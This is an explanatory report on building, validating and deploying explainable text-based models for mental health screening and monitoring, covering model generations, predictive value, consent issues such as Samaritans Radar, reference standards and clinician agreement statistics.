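# Explainable Real-Time Models for Mental Health Assessment from Online Text: Design, Clinical Validation and Deployment

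## Background: how online text becomes a clinical estimate

Assessing mental health from online text means using software to estimate a person's symptoms or risk from what they write in public posts, forum threads, messages to a clinician and conversations with a chatbot. The software uses a statistical model fitted to earlier examples and usually outputs a number, such as the probability that the writer has serious depressive symptoms. A real-time system produces the number while there is still time to act on it. An explainable system also gives reasons that a clinician can check.

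Psychiatrists began this kind of research in the late 1990s by reading forums by hand. Researchers turned to machine learning in the early 2010s and have since built hundreds of prototypes. Most of the intended users are clinicians, who already have established ways of assessing someone's mental health.

### What an assessment involves

A psychological assessment combines information about one person from several sources to answer a question. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) lists the usual sources: existing records, an interview with the person, observation of behaviour, conversations with relatives or teachers, and formal tests. The interview is the foundation of many assessments because it lets the clinician take a history, observe the person and decide what to test next. *Psychological testing and psychological assessment*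 (2001), a review that drew on more than 125 meta-analyses, concluded that each method supplies information the others do not, and that clinicians who rely on interviews alone are prone to understanding the person incompletely.

Assessments also differ in purpose, and Kohlert and Lambe distinguish several in *Clinical Assessment*. Screening identifies people who may need a closer look. Diagnosis matches a person's symptoms to a defined disorder. Case formulation explains how the person's history, habits of thought and circumstances may have produced the problem. Treatment monitoring repeats a measurement during therapy so that the psychologist can change the plan if the client is not improving.

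Text tools are best suited to screening and monitoring, which call for frequent, cheap and provisional measurements that a clinician then follows up. Diagnosis and formulation need facts that people seldom volunteer in writing, such as how long a symptom has lasted or what else might explain it. No stream of messages would replace an assessment like the one in Kohlert and Lambe's worked case, which takes almost ten hours for a ten-year-old with reading difficulties, including six hours of cognitive testing. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, which analysed the Facebook activity of people with clinically confirmed diagnoses, similarly compares such data to an X-ray or a blood test, as one more piece of information for the clinician to weigh.

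*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten large language models with 108 mostly early-career clinicians. A trained simulation patient acted out three psychiatric interviews, one each for depression, mania and schizophrenia. The clinicians watched the video, while the models read only the transcript. Both groups rated 100 symptoms as absent, present or not assessable, and three experts set the correct answers. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (both since superseded), were 72% accurate, compared with a mean of 68% for the clinicians. Nine of the symptoms, such as motor restlessness and blunted affect, depend on seeing the person. Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 rated these symptoms "not assessable" 63% of the time, whereas this was never the clinicians' most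 common answer.

So a transcript contained most of what the raters needed, but it came from an interview in which a professional had asked about symptoms one after another. Most online text is written without an interviewer to ask follow-up questions, as a clinician would. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text Psychometrics* that a person may have a symptom and never mention it, and that "I am sad" can accurately describe both mild and severe sadness.

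### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a man in treatment for depression writes to his clinic through its messaging service at two in the morning: "Still not sleeping. I cancelled on my sister again and I don't see the point of Thursday's session." The message and the numbers that follow are invented, but the steps are ordinary.

*Collection.* The messaging service sends the tool the text, the time and an identifier for the sender. The designers have already chosen whether the tool scores individual messages or users. A post-level model scores this message alone. A user-level model scores the man based on this message and everything else he has written over some period, so it can detect a change in him, but it needs a history of his writing.

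The software splits the text into words or fragments of words and converts them into numbers, called features. The simplest features are counts. For example, a post might contain one phrase about poor sleep, one about withdrawal from other people, one about hopelessness, and three first-person pronouns. The alternative is an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives the text a position in an abstract space where passages with similar meanings lie close together. People can interpret counts easily, but the individual numbers in an embedding mean very little to them.

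*Score.* A common choice of model is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total z into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Developers train the model by adjusting the weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of past messages as closely as possible. If the constant is −4.0 and the weights are 0.8 for the sleep phrase, 0.7 for withdrawal, 1.5 for hopelessness and 0.1 for each pronoun, then z is −0.7 and p is about 0.33.

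*Explanation.* This model is simple enough that its arithmetic explains its output. The phrase "don't see the point" added 1.5 to the total, more than any other feature, and without it the probability would have been 0.10. This explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. Larger models have no such sum to inspect, so their explanations need separate testing.

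The tool compares the probability with an alert threshold set by the clinic. A message with a probability between 0.30 and 0.40 goes to the top of someone's list if the threshold is 0.30, but waits with the others if it is 0.40.

*Human review.* A psychologist opens the alert and reads the message alongside the man's record. "The point of Thursday's session" might be a remark about his life or a complaint about the session. The score doesn't show which, so the psychologist can ring him and ask. The software may take only seconds to reach this stage, but the review has to wait for whoever is on duty.

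Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan (2024), in *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media*, describe a common research workflow of collection, cleaning, feature extraction, modelling and explanation. The workflow leaves out sending someone an alert and acting on it, the two steps that would make the software a clinical tool. Low and colleagues make a related point about measurement. Validity belongs to the output of the whole chain, so testing one component well does not show that the final number is valid.

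### Three generations of model

The earliest studies used no model. In *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, Owen (2024) traces them to November 1999, when psychiatrists monitored the psychiatry section of a Norwegian health forum and observed that users who wrote about sadness or resignation usually received constructive replies. About a decade later, Moreno and colleagues examined the Facebook profiles of 200 university students and clinically screened those who agreed. Students whose status updates mentioned symptoms of depression were more than twice as likely to be at risk of it.

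The first automatic methods counted words. A lexicon is a list of words and phrases that express one idea, and the program counts how many of them appear in a text. The General Inquirer did this on commercial computers in the 1960s and inspired Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which psychologists still use widely. The appeal of these counts is that anyone can retrace them. Their weakness is that they match exact words regardless of context. Low and colleagues note that a lexicon containing "worthless" will miss "unworthy", and that "depressed" counts the same in "maybe I'm depressed" as in a definite statement. They also judge that LIWC covers most mental health symptoms poorly, including hopelessness and suicidal thoughts.

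The best-known study of this generation is *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, 2013). The researchers paid online workers to complete the CES-D, a 20-item questionnaire about depressive symptoms in the past week, and asked for access to their Twitter accounts. Of the 1,583 people who finished the task, 476 met the study's conditions, and 171 of those scored above the cut-off for depression. The researchers collected a year of posts for each person, more than two million in all. They derived 188 features, including LIWC counts, hours of posting, replies to other users and mentions of antidepressants, and used them to train a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary that best separates two groups. The model classified about 70 to 72% of people correctly, compared with 64% if everyone had been labelled "not depressed".

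Questionnaires are slow to collect. In 2014 a second team instead searched Twitter automatically for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and counted the people who wrote them as cases. This kind of substitute for a clinical assessment is called a proxy label. Proxy labels made far larger datasets possible. A Reddit collection published in 2017 holds the posts of 9,210 users with a self-declared diagnosis, which nobody could verify, and 107,274 users without one.

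Fine-tuned encoders form the second generation. An encoder is a neural network that turns text into embeddings, and the most influential one is BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers). Its developers trained it on a large body of text, including all of English Wikipedia, by hiding words and adjusting the network until it could predict them from the words on either side. A research team can then fine-tune it by training it further on a few thousand labelled posts, so that it learns to sort them into categories such as depressed and not depressed. Because each word's embedding depends on the words around it, BERT can treat "don't see the point" as a phrase. The gain over older methods varies. Owen describes a 2020 study of tweets that compared BERT with a support vector machine on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. BERT scored 77% against 65% when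 cases and non-cases were equally common, but the advantage vanished on a more realistic mixture with cases in the minority. *Head versus heart*, a comparison on a single set of Facebook data, also found little advantage. BERT's estimates of depression correlated with people's actual scores at 0.31, compared with 0.28 for LIWC counts and 0.25 for age and gender alone.

Large generative models are the third generation. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, for example to rate the hopelessness in a message from 0 to 3, and the model writes the answer. The model needs no labelled examples for the task, which is useful because labels are scarce in this field. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, used six such models to score a wide range of symptoms from one-minute spoken diaries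 that 108 people recorded daily for two weeks. Low and colleagues recommend these models, where feasible, for their predictive performance, but name two difficulties. The strongest models mostly run on their owners' servers, so a clinic would have to send patients' words to an outside company. And when a user asks such a model for its reasons, the reply can sound convincing without describing the computation that produced the score. Small choices in the set-up also affect performance. When Lenz and colleagues added the official symptom definitions to the instructions, the two best models improved slightly, but average performance across all ten fell.

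### Measures of accuracy

Evaluators test every generation of model by comparing its output with a reference standard, the judgement or measurement that counts as correct. A separate section covers how good that standard is and how closely clinicians agree with one another. When a tool either flags a person or does not, two figures describe how its output compares with the standard. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag.

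Neither figure tells a psychologist what an alert is worth. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are true cases, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of true cases among everyone assessed. Take 10,000 people, of whom 1% are cases, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
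| Non-cases | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 90 of the 100 cases and raises 495 false alarms, so the positive predictive value is 90 / 585, or about 15%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When cases are rare, the second term of the denominator dominates, because even a small error rate applies to a very large group. Raising sensitivity to 100% would lift the predictive value only to 17%, while raising specificity to 99% would lift it to 48%. The same tool would reach 82% in a clinic where one person in five is a case. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99% of people, compared with 95% for the tool in the table.

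De Choudhury and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 0.74 and a sensitivity of 0.63 in a sample where 36% of people were cases, which implies a specificity of about 88%. If the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a population with 1% prevalence, about one alert in twenty would be correct.

Most models produce a graded score, and their sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold applied to it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* analysed the posts of 683 emergency-department patients, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression. Using language from before the first recorded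 diagnosis, its model reached an AUC of 0.69, so given one patient from each group, it would rank the pair correctly about seven times in ten. This respectable result roughly matched the accuracy of screening questionnaires, but it is far from sufficient to justify acting on one person's score.

AUC depends only on how a model ranks messages. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged, even though the probabilities would now be wrong. Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match observed rates, so among messages with a predicted probability of 0.30, about 30 in 100 should turn out to be cases. The invented clinic relies on calibration when it uses its threshold of 0.30 to decide whom to ring. Low and colleagues warn that scores which look like confidence levels are often poorly calibrated. Developers often rebalance their training data so that cases are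 less rare, which can make calibration worse. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the predicted probabilities will be too high for the population in which the tool is used.

### What the published studies contain

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent review of this research. Bleuze, Fort and colleagues searched five databases, screened 2,472 papers and kept 201, all published between 2019 and 2024. They count both encoders and generative models as language models, but most of the studies use encoders. BERT itself appears in 62% of the studies and GPT-4 in 5%. Nearly three-quarters of the studies concern depression, and about as many use English text.

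The text came from social media or forums in 66% of the studies, and 73% used binary labels, such as "depression" against "no depression". Such labels are of little use to a psychologist who wants to know whether a client is getting worse. Only 8.5% of the papers state that trained clinicians supplied the labels, though others may have used clinicians without reporting it. Some of the remaining studies used established questionnaires, but 68% either relied on a home-made method, such as keywords or the forum where a post appeared, or did not say how the data were labelled. About 61% did not give the number of people in their datasets, so a reader cannot tell whether ten thousand posts came from five thousand writers or from fifty.

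In 38% of the papers, at least one author had a medical affiliation. Papers without such an author used social media data significantly more often. This may be partly because a computer science department can download Reddit posts but not clinical interviews.

Of the studies, 93% report standard classification measures such as those above. None describes a rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting, and to the reviewers' knowledge none of the 201 systems is in routine mental health care. That last finding covers only part of the field, because Bleuze and colleagues left out preprints, papers in languages other than English, papers that were not openly available, and every system without a transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT. They also relied on what the papers reported, and they acknowledge that they may have missed deployments described elsewhere. Their sample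 would not include a crisis line that sorts its queue with a word-count model, or a commercial product whose maker has published nothing.

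## Choosing the clinical use, the text and the terms of consent

A model that sorts posts into "depressed" and "not depressed" has no clinical use until someone receives its output and can act on it. The same score could go to an outreach team looking for people who have never seen a psychologist, or to a psychologist who already has an appointment with the writer. The two differ in what they can do, how quickly they can do it, and how serious an error would be for them.

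### Four uses

| Use | Who reads the output | What they can do, and how soon | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening people not in care | An outreach or primary care team | Offer a questionnaire or an appointment, within days or weeks | A stranger learns that software has judged them unwell | The person stays outside care, as they would have without the tool |
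| Sorting incoming messages by urgency | The clinician on duty | Reply, telephone or call emergency services, within minutes or hours | Someone else's message waits longer | An urgent message waits behind routine ones |
| Monitoring a known patient between sessions | The treating psychologist or a colleague | Ring the patient, bring the appointment forward or change the plan, within a day or so | An unnecessary call and perhaps some loss of trust | The patient gets worse unnoticed until the next session |
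| Preparing material for an assessment | The psychologist who will do the interview | Ask about it, at the appointment | A few minutes spent on a wrong lead | A topic may not come up, though the interview can still reveal it |

Screening requires the highest specificity, because most of the people scanned are well. Even with a good tool, most alarms will be false, so screening needs a cheap second step, such as a questionnaire, and a service with room for the people it finds.

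Sorting messages tolerates more error as long as staff eventually read them all, because the tool only has to put them in a sensible order. If staff stop reading the messages at the bottom, nobody will see the cases the tool ranked too low. Timing also matters. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, found that such language was most likely between midnight and six in the morning, when few services are open.

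Monitoring depends on change within one person. *In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) compared the phone text of five teenagers before a suicide-related hospital admission with each teenager's own average. Four of the five used more suicide-related language and wrote more negatively in the ten days before admission. Both measures also rose at other times, so a psychologist who receives such an alert needs to see what changed. A patient who stops writing may be better or much worse, so the tool should then show "no estimate" instead of a low score.

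For an assessment, the psychologist needs a dated summary with the passages that support it. Speed hardly matters, and a single number is of little help. In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) treat tools that write such summaries separately from those that measure symptoms. They would test whether the summaries save clinicians time or improve their decisions, and they warn that a summary can agree well with an expert's and still omit something critical to safety.

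### Four kinds of text

Public posts are the only one of the four main sources that a service can collect without first meeting the writer or arranging access with a chatbot company. They contain what people are willing to tell an audience, and they leave out people who don't post and much of what posters write elsewhere. In Bloom and colleagues' two main groups of teenagers, about 12% of the entries flagged as suicide-related came from apps with no obvious audience, such as a browser's search box or a notes app. People who post publicly expect followers and perhaps strangers to read their posts, but have no particular reason to expect a clinician to read them.

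Patients who write to their care team expect a clinician to read the message, and may expect it sooner than the clinic can manage. These messages are often about appointments and prescriptions, and mention symptoms only in passing. A dataset of them excludes people who are not in care and patients who prefer to telephone. Patients who expect a psychologist to read a message do not necessarily expect software to score it, so the clinic still has to ask for their consent.

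Writing elicited for an assessment comes closest to an interview, because the psychologist chooses the question. The writer also knows who is asking and why. *Capturing additional variance in impact of adolescent depression from free text* (Matar, Lossio-Ventura and colleagues, 2026) used written answers from 153 adolescents and 106 parents in the depression section of a standard assessment. The researchers used language models to search the answers for 80 outcomes that matter to depressed adolescents and those around them, then tested whether this information helped to explain the impact of the depression beyond what the symptom scale captured. The drawback of elicited writing is that answering takes effort, especially when the clinic asks every day. Treves and colleagues had survey answers for only 33% of the days around their participants' admissions, compared with typed text for 96%.

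Chatbots may reach people whom clinics never see. In a survey of 1,500 young adults in the United States, 34% had turned to AI chatbots for mental health support, and this use was associated with more symptoms of anxiety and depression, according to Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026). *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) is an early attempt to estimate the severity of depression from such conversations. A chatbot can ask follow-up questions, but its messages also shape what the person writes next, so a new version of the chatbot could change the scores even if patients' symptoms stayed the same. People writing to a chatbot expect software to answer, so a call from a psychologist would come as a shock unless the company had told them it might happen.

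### Samaritans Radar

In 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, tried to find people in distress through their public posts. Its free web application, Samaritans Radar, scanned tweets from the people a subscriber followed. Samaritans said at launch that an algorithm looked for specific keywords and phrases, then emailed the subscriber a link to any matching tweet and guidance on how to respond. The phrases included "help me" and "hate myself", according to The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll vulnerable tweeters*.

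Subscribers signed up for the app, but the charity did not ask or notify the people whose tweets it scanned. Each subscriber could follow hundreds of accounts. The app launched on 29 October, and by the following day it was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts, according to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*.

The design also relied on the backers' mistaken assumption that people who follow someone on Twitter are friends who wish them well, as TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* pointed out. A bully could subscribe as easily as a friend and receive an email whenever the victim seemed to be struggling. Samaritans later listed this among users' concerns, along with the lack of consent and the fear that people would censor their own tweets, making Twitter a less safe place to look for support.

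Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after launch, and apologised a week later. It deleted all the data, and Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) reported the final closure in March. A better algorithm would not have saved the project, because more accurate alerts would have helped bullies as well as friends, and the people scanned would still not have consented.

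### Monitoring with consent

Researchers at Columbia University have worked with far more private text, which teenagers agreed to share. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (September 2026) reported that large language models could use teenagers' smartphone data to predict the emergence of depressed moods within days. The team is developing an app that would respond to a prediction by nudging the teenager towards more positive thought patterns, whereas Samaritans Radar alerted other people and not the writer.

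Isaac Treves, who led the September study, describes its material as "smartphone text entries". In the group's two earlier 2026 papers (Bloom and colleagues; Treves and colleagues), a text entry is a message, search, post or note captured by EARS, a research app that records every character typed in any app. The September study appears to use the same kind of record. The earlier papers are about suicide, so their results are little evidence of how accurately the newer models predict mood, but they describe what participants agreed to.

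The two main groups in Bloom and colleagues' study installed EARS for six or twelve months. Participants under 18 gave assent and a caregiver gave permission. Software removed passwords and card numbers, then names, places and telephone numbers. EARS did not record incoming messages. The researchers analysed the text only after they had finished collecting it, so nobody monitored it live or intervened because of it. A clinic that intends to phone people is therefore asking for more than these teenagers agreed to. Its consent form has to mention the calls, because even people who have accepted monitoring may be surprised to receive one.

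One person's consent also does not cover the people they write about. The clinicians who read the five hospitalised teenagers' messages also learned about a friend's suicidal behaviour. In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* (Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues, 2026), 79 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour let an app capture their screens every five seconds while they used their phones, for 28 days. Screenshots include what other people have written, and those people had not joined the study.

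### Scanning people who have not asked for it

One argument for scanning is that it can reach people whom a clinic would miss if it waited for referrals. Owen reports that the students in Moreno and colleagues' study often mentioned symptoms on Facebook to gain support or attention, yet were reluctant to seek help in person. Another argument compares scanning to a rescue, because a passer-by who sees someone about to jump from a bridge does not stop to ask for consent. Samaritans similarly argued that the vital interests at stake probably exempted its app from parts of data protection law.

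The argument from rescue depends on the danger being clear, and in text it seldom is. Bloom and colleagues compiled a list of words and phrases that teenagers use about suicide, and it flagged 8,247 of the 2.14 million entries in one group. Staff read every flagged entry and found that only 53% were about suicide. An estimated 14.5% of those, or about one in thirteen of all flagged entries, were serious expressions of the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Jokes and exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms" (for "kill myself"), made up about a fifth of the suicide-related entries, and teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour made such jokes no more often than the others.

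These teenagers were at raised risk, so the proportion would probably be lower among the general public. GPT-4o mini, the small and now old language model that the researchers tried, picked out 65% of the earnest entries. Only about a third of the entries it flagged were earnest, and each false alarm means that someone has read a private joke. A newer model might do better, but some of the difficulty would remain, because even the clinicians who coded the entries struggled to recognise true intent without more context.

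Scanning can also change what people write. Bloom and colleagues note that young people already use coded terms such as "sewerslide" to get past filters, and that under surveillance they may disclose less or move to platforms with less monitoring, so a fall in suicidal language would not show that fewer people were suicidal. The software would have less text to analyse, and people would lose a place where they could describe their distress and support one another. Treves and colleagues warn that unnecessary interventions can cause stigma and mistrust of medicine, which would be especially damaging among people who already avoid services.

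The same researchers report that vulnerable young people in their group's studies found careful, safeguarded data collection highly acceptable, though they add that some families may not want it. These young people had joined a study, so their answers support monitoring by agreement but are weak evidence of what people who were never asked would think. The objections of Twitter users to Samaritans Radar are better evidence of that, although protesters are not a representative sample either. Clinicians may care most about whether the output contains enough context to act on. In the five hospital cases, the two clinicians found quarrels with friends and family that the software largely missed.

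Arnaout and colleagues recommend asking both patients and clinicians whether they accept how a tool gathers data and reports back. Half of the 135 papers in their review of language technology for mental health relied only on technical measures such as accuracy, which cannot show whether anyone would want the tool.

Researchers and services can reach people outside care without covert scanning. Researchers can ask people before screening them, as Moreno and colleagues did. Owen suggests that platforms could invite users to donate a post for research when they publish it. A service can also ask people how they are. Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026) describes a project that surveyed high-risk adults and adolescents through their phones and forecast 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened. That figure is a sensitivity, so it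 does not show how many alerts were false, and surveys depend on people answering them. But people who fill in a survey know that they are disclosing something and to whom.

Until a trial shows that strangers benefit from having their online posts scanned, a clinic has good reason to start with its own patients and to ask for their consent first.

### A statement of intended use

A one-page statement of intended use records these choices before anyone builds or buys the tool. The example below is for the invented outpatient clinic whose patient wrote at two in the morning. Data protection and medical-device law add further requirements.

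| Item | The clinic's statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help psychologists notice between weekly sessions that a patient's depressive symptoms may be getting worse |
| Patients | Adults in treatment for depression who write to the clinic in English and have agreed in writing |
| Exclusions | Patients in acute crisis, whom staff follow by telephone |
| Text | Messages that the patient sends through the clinic's own service after agreeing; no social media, chatbot conversations or other phone data |
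| Output | The probability that symptoms have worsened since the last session, the phrases that raised it, and a link to the full message; "no estimate" if the patient has written too little |
| Reader | The duty psychologist, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays; the treating psychologist sees all alerts before the next session |
| Response | Within two working hours, the duty psychologist reads the message and the record, then rings the patient, brings the appointment forward or notes why no action is necessary |
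| Nights and weekends | Nobody reads alerts. An automatic reply tells the patient this and gives the number of a crisis line. A message sent at 2 a.m. on a weekday waits until 9 a.m. |
| Cost of a false alarm | About ten minutes of staff time, and possibly an unwanted call |
| Cost of a missed case | Up to a week of unnoticed deterioration. To limit this, staff still read every message within one working day, whatever its score |
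| Uses the clinic rules out | Making a diagnosis, predicting suicide, ending treatment, or treating a low score as proof that a patient is safe |
| What patients agree to | Software scores their messages, the psychologists named above see the results, and one of them may ring. Patients can refuse or stop at any time without any effect on their treatment |
| Other people | Staff do not contact friends or relatives mentioned in a message unless someone is in immediate danger |
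| Changes | A new source of text, a new reader or a new purpose requires a new statement and fresh consent |

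## Choosing the standard of comparison: questionnaires, diagnoses and clinicians' ratings

The hypothetical clinic's tool outputs the probability that a patient's symptoms have worsened since the last session. Testing that output requires a reference standard, which is a finding, made by other means, of whether the symptoms did worsen. Accuracy figures measure only agreement with this standard, so a model can score well by reproducing its mistakes.

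### Seven standards, from weakest to strongest

The ranking below is for one question: is this person depressed, and how severely?

| Standard | What it measures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Forum membership | Interest in a condition | Counts relatives, professionals and campaigners as cases, and misses patients who never join |
| Self-declared diagnosis | Willingness to announce a diagnosis in public | The diagnosis may be old, mistaken or a joke, and the comparison group contains cases who kept quiet |
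| Crowd annotation | How unwell a text looks to lay readers | Paid readers have little training and may overrate risk |
| One clinician's rating of the text | How one trained reader interprets it | Mixes the writer's state with the reader's habits |
| A panel's rating of the text | What several trained readers make of it together | Evens out individual habits, but the panel still cannot see what the writer left out |
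| PHQ-9 or BDI-II | Symptoms the person reports over the past two weeks | People under-report, over-report or misread their own moods, and physical illness can raise the score |
| Structured interview | Whether the person meets diagnostic criteria | Costs the most, and may take place weeks before or after the person wrote the text |

The PHQ-9 has nine questions and is scored from 0 to 27, while the BDI-II has 21 questions and is scored from 0 to 63. In a structured interview, a trained interviewer works through set questions about each diagnostic criterion and follows up vague answers. Questionnaires and structured interviews both cover symptoms that a writer may never mention, so they rank above even a panel of experts reading the text.

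The ranking of these standards can change with the question. If the clinic wants to know which message to answer first, a panel's rating is more useful than an earlier questionnaire, because urgency depends on what the patient has just written. For tracking changes from week to week, a repeated PHQ-9 is better than a single diagnostic interview, because a diagnosis of depression can stay the same while the symptoms get much worse.

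In Bleuze and colleagues' review, fewer than one in ten papers reported labels from trained clinicians, partly because clinicians' time is expensive.

### Proxy labels tested on patients

Researchers usually test a model trained on proxy labels against more labels of the same kind. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) instead tested three such models on people with a clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia.

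The first model's cases were 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation's Twitter account. The second model's were 412 people who had written on Twitter that they had a schizophrenia diagnosis. The third model's were 153 people whose statements of diagnosis two psychiatrists had judged genuine after reading each statement with the ten posts before it and the ten after. The comparison groups for these three models were Twitter users with similar levels of activity who had not mentioned schizophrenia. A fourth model was trained on 68 patients, diagnosed with the help of a structured interview, and 46 healthy volunteers. All four models were then tested on the same 20 other patients and 9 other volunteers.

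| Source of the training labels | AUC on data of the same kind | AUC on the patient test | Patients flagged, of 20 | Volunteers flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-declared diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-declared, checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

An AUC of 0.20 is worse than guessing and means that healthy volunteers usually scored higher than patients. The model trained on followers had learned to detect public discussion of schizophrenia rather than the illness itself. It gave heavy weight to terms such as "mental health", "illness" and "stigma", and classed one volunteer as a case partly because of phrases like "are you bad for my mental health". The patients rarely wrote about such things, and one posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

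The labels may not explain all of the drop in performance. The three proxy models were trained on Twitter data, but 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook, and the patients' accounts were largely private. The fourth model had an advantage because it was trained on the same mixture of platforms as the test. The exact figures are also uncertain because the test included only 29 people. Still, the researchers could not have predicted the failure from the usual checks on each model's own kind of data, because the model with the highest AUC on those checks had the lowest AUC on patients.

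### Agreement and kappa

A clinician's rating avoids these problems, but it is a poor standard if a second clinician would give a different rating. The simplest check is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. That percentage overstates the raters' reliability when most items are unremarkable.

Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 posts and each flags 10 as needing a reply that day:

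| | Second clinician flags | Second clinician does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First clinician does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 posts. But two people who each flagged 10 posts at random would also agree on most of them. They would both flag a post with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both leave it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so their expected agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

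kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Kappa depends on how common the flag is. If each clinician had flagged 50 posts and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when a category is rare. For the two clinicians above, AC1 is 0.88.

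That can overstate agreement. In *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators labelled 60 Reddit posts for several kinds of crisis. For past self-harm, kappa was −0.03 and AC1 was 0.93. Together these values imply that one annotator applied the label to three posts, the other applied it to one, and they never chose the same post. AC1 was high because they agreed that the other 56 posts showed no past self-harm. A developer should therefore publish the full table of counts. A clinic most needs to know how often one clinician flags a message that another has flagged, and it can work this out from the table. In the invented example, this happens half the time.

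### How far clinicians agree about text

Experts can agree well under favourable conditions. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, asked four specialists to rate suicide risk as none, low, moderate or severe for 245 people who had posted on SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people struggling with suicidal thoughts. Average agreement between pairs of specialists was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and, like kappa, equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

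Two of the specialists had detailed instructions that listed risk factors under thoughts, feelings, logistics and context. Their agreement was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the two who had only the definitions of the four risk levels. The instructions also appear to have affected the ratings. Of the 58 people whom the first pair jointly placed at low risk, the second pair placed 34 at moderate risk. Crowd workers had the detailed instructions too, but their agreement was only 0.55, and they rated 26 of the specialists' 50 low-risk cases as moderate or severe.

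One of the rules makes these labels unsuitable for monitoring. Shing and colleagues told raters never to lower a rating because of a later post, so someone who wrote "I'm going to kill myself" and later "I've decided not to kill myself" stayed at severe risk. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but the resulting label records the person's worst moment rather than their current state. No one followed up the writers either, so the specialists' agreement doesn't establish that their ratings were correct.

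More recent studies use conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated 151 such conversations, with at least three ratings for each. Pairs of clinicians chose the same level of risk severity 75.3% of the time. Agreement was highest for self-harm (83.9%) and lowest for suicide (65.7%).

These percentages include agreement by chance and agreement on easy cases. Each conversation received separate ratings for suicide, self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence, and in more than half of the 604 combinations of conversation and risk, the clinicians' consensus was that the risk was not active. The study's higher overall figure of 89.4% instead measures how well the chatbot behaved.

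The distinction matters when reading the other two studies, which also concern the chatbot's conduct. In Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 15 clinicians judged how safely chatbots handled simulated users, some of them suicidal. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave the same rating 43% of the time, and they agreed least, at 36%, on whether the chatbot had taken appropriate action. Belli and colleagues blamed limited training and unclear differences between the response options.

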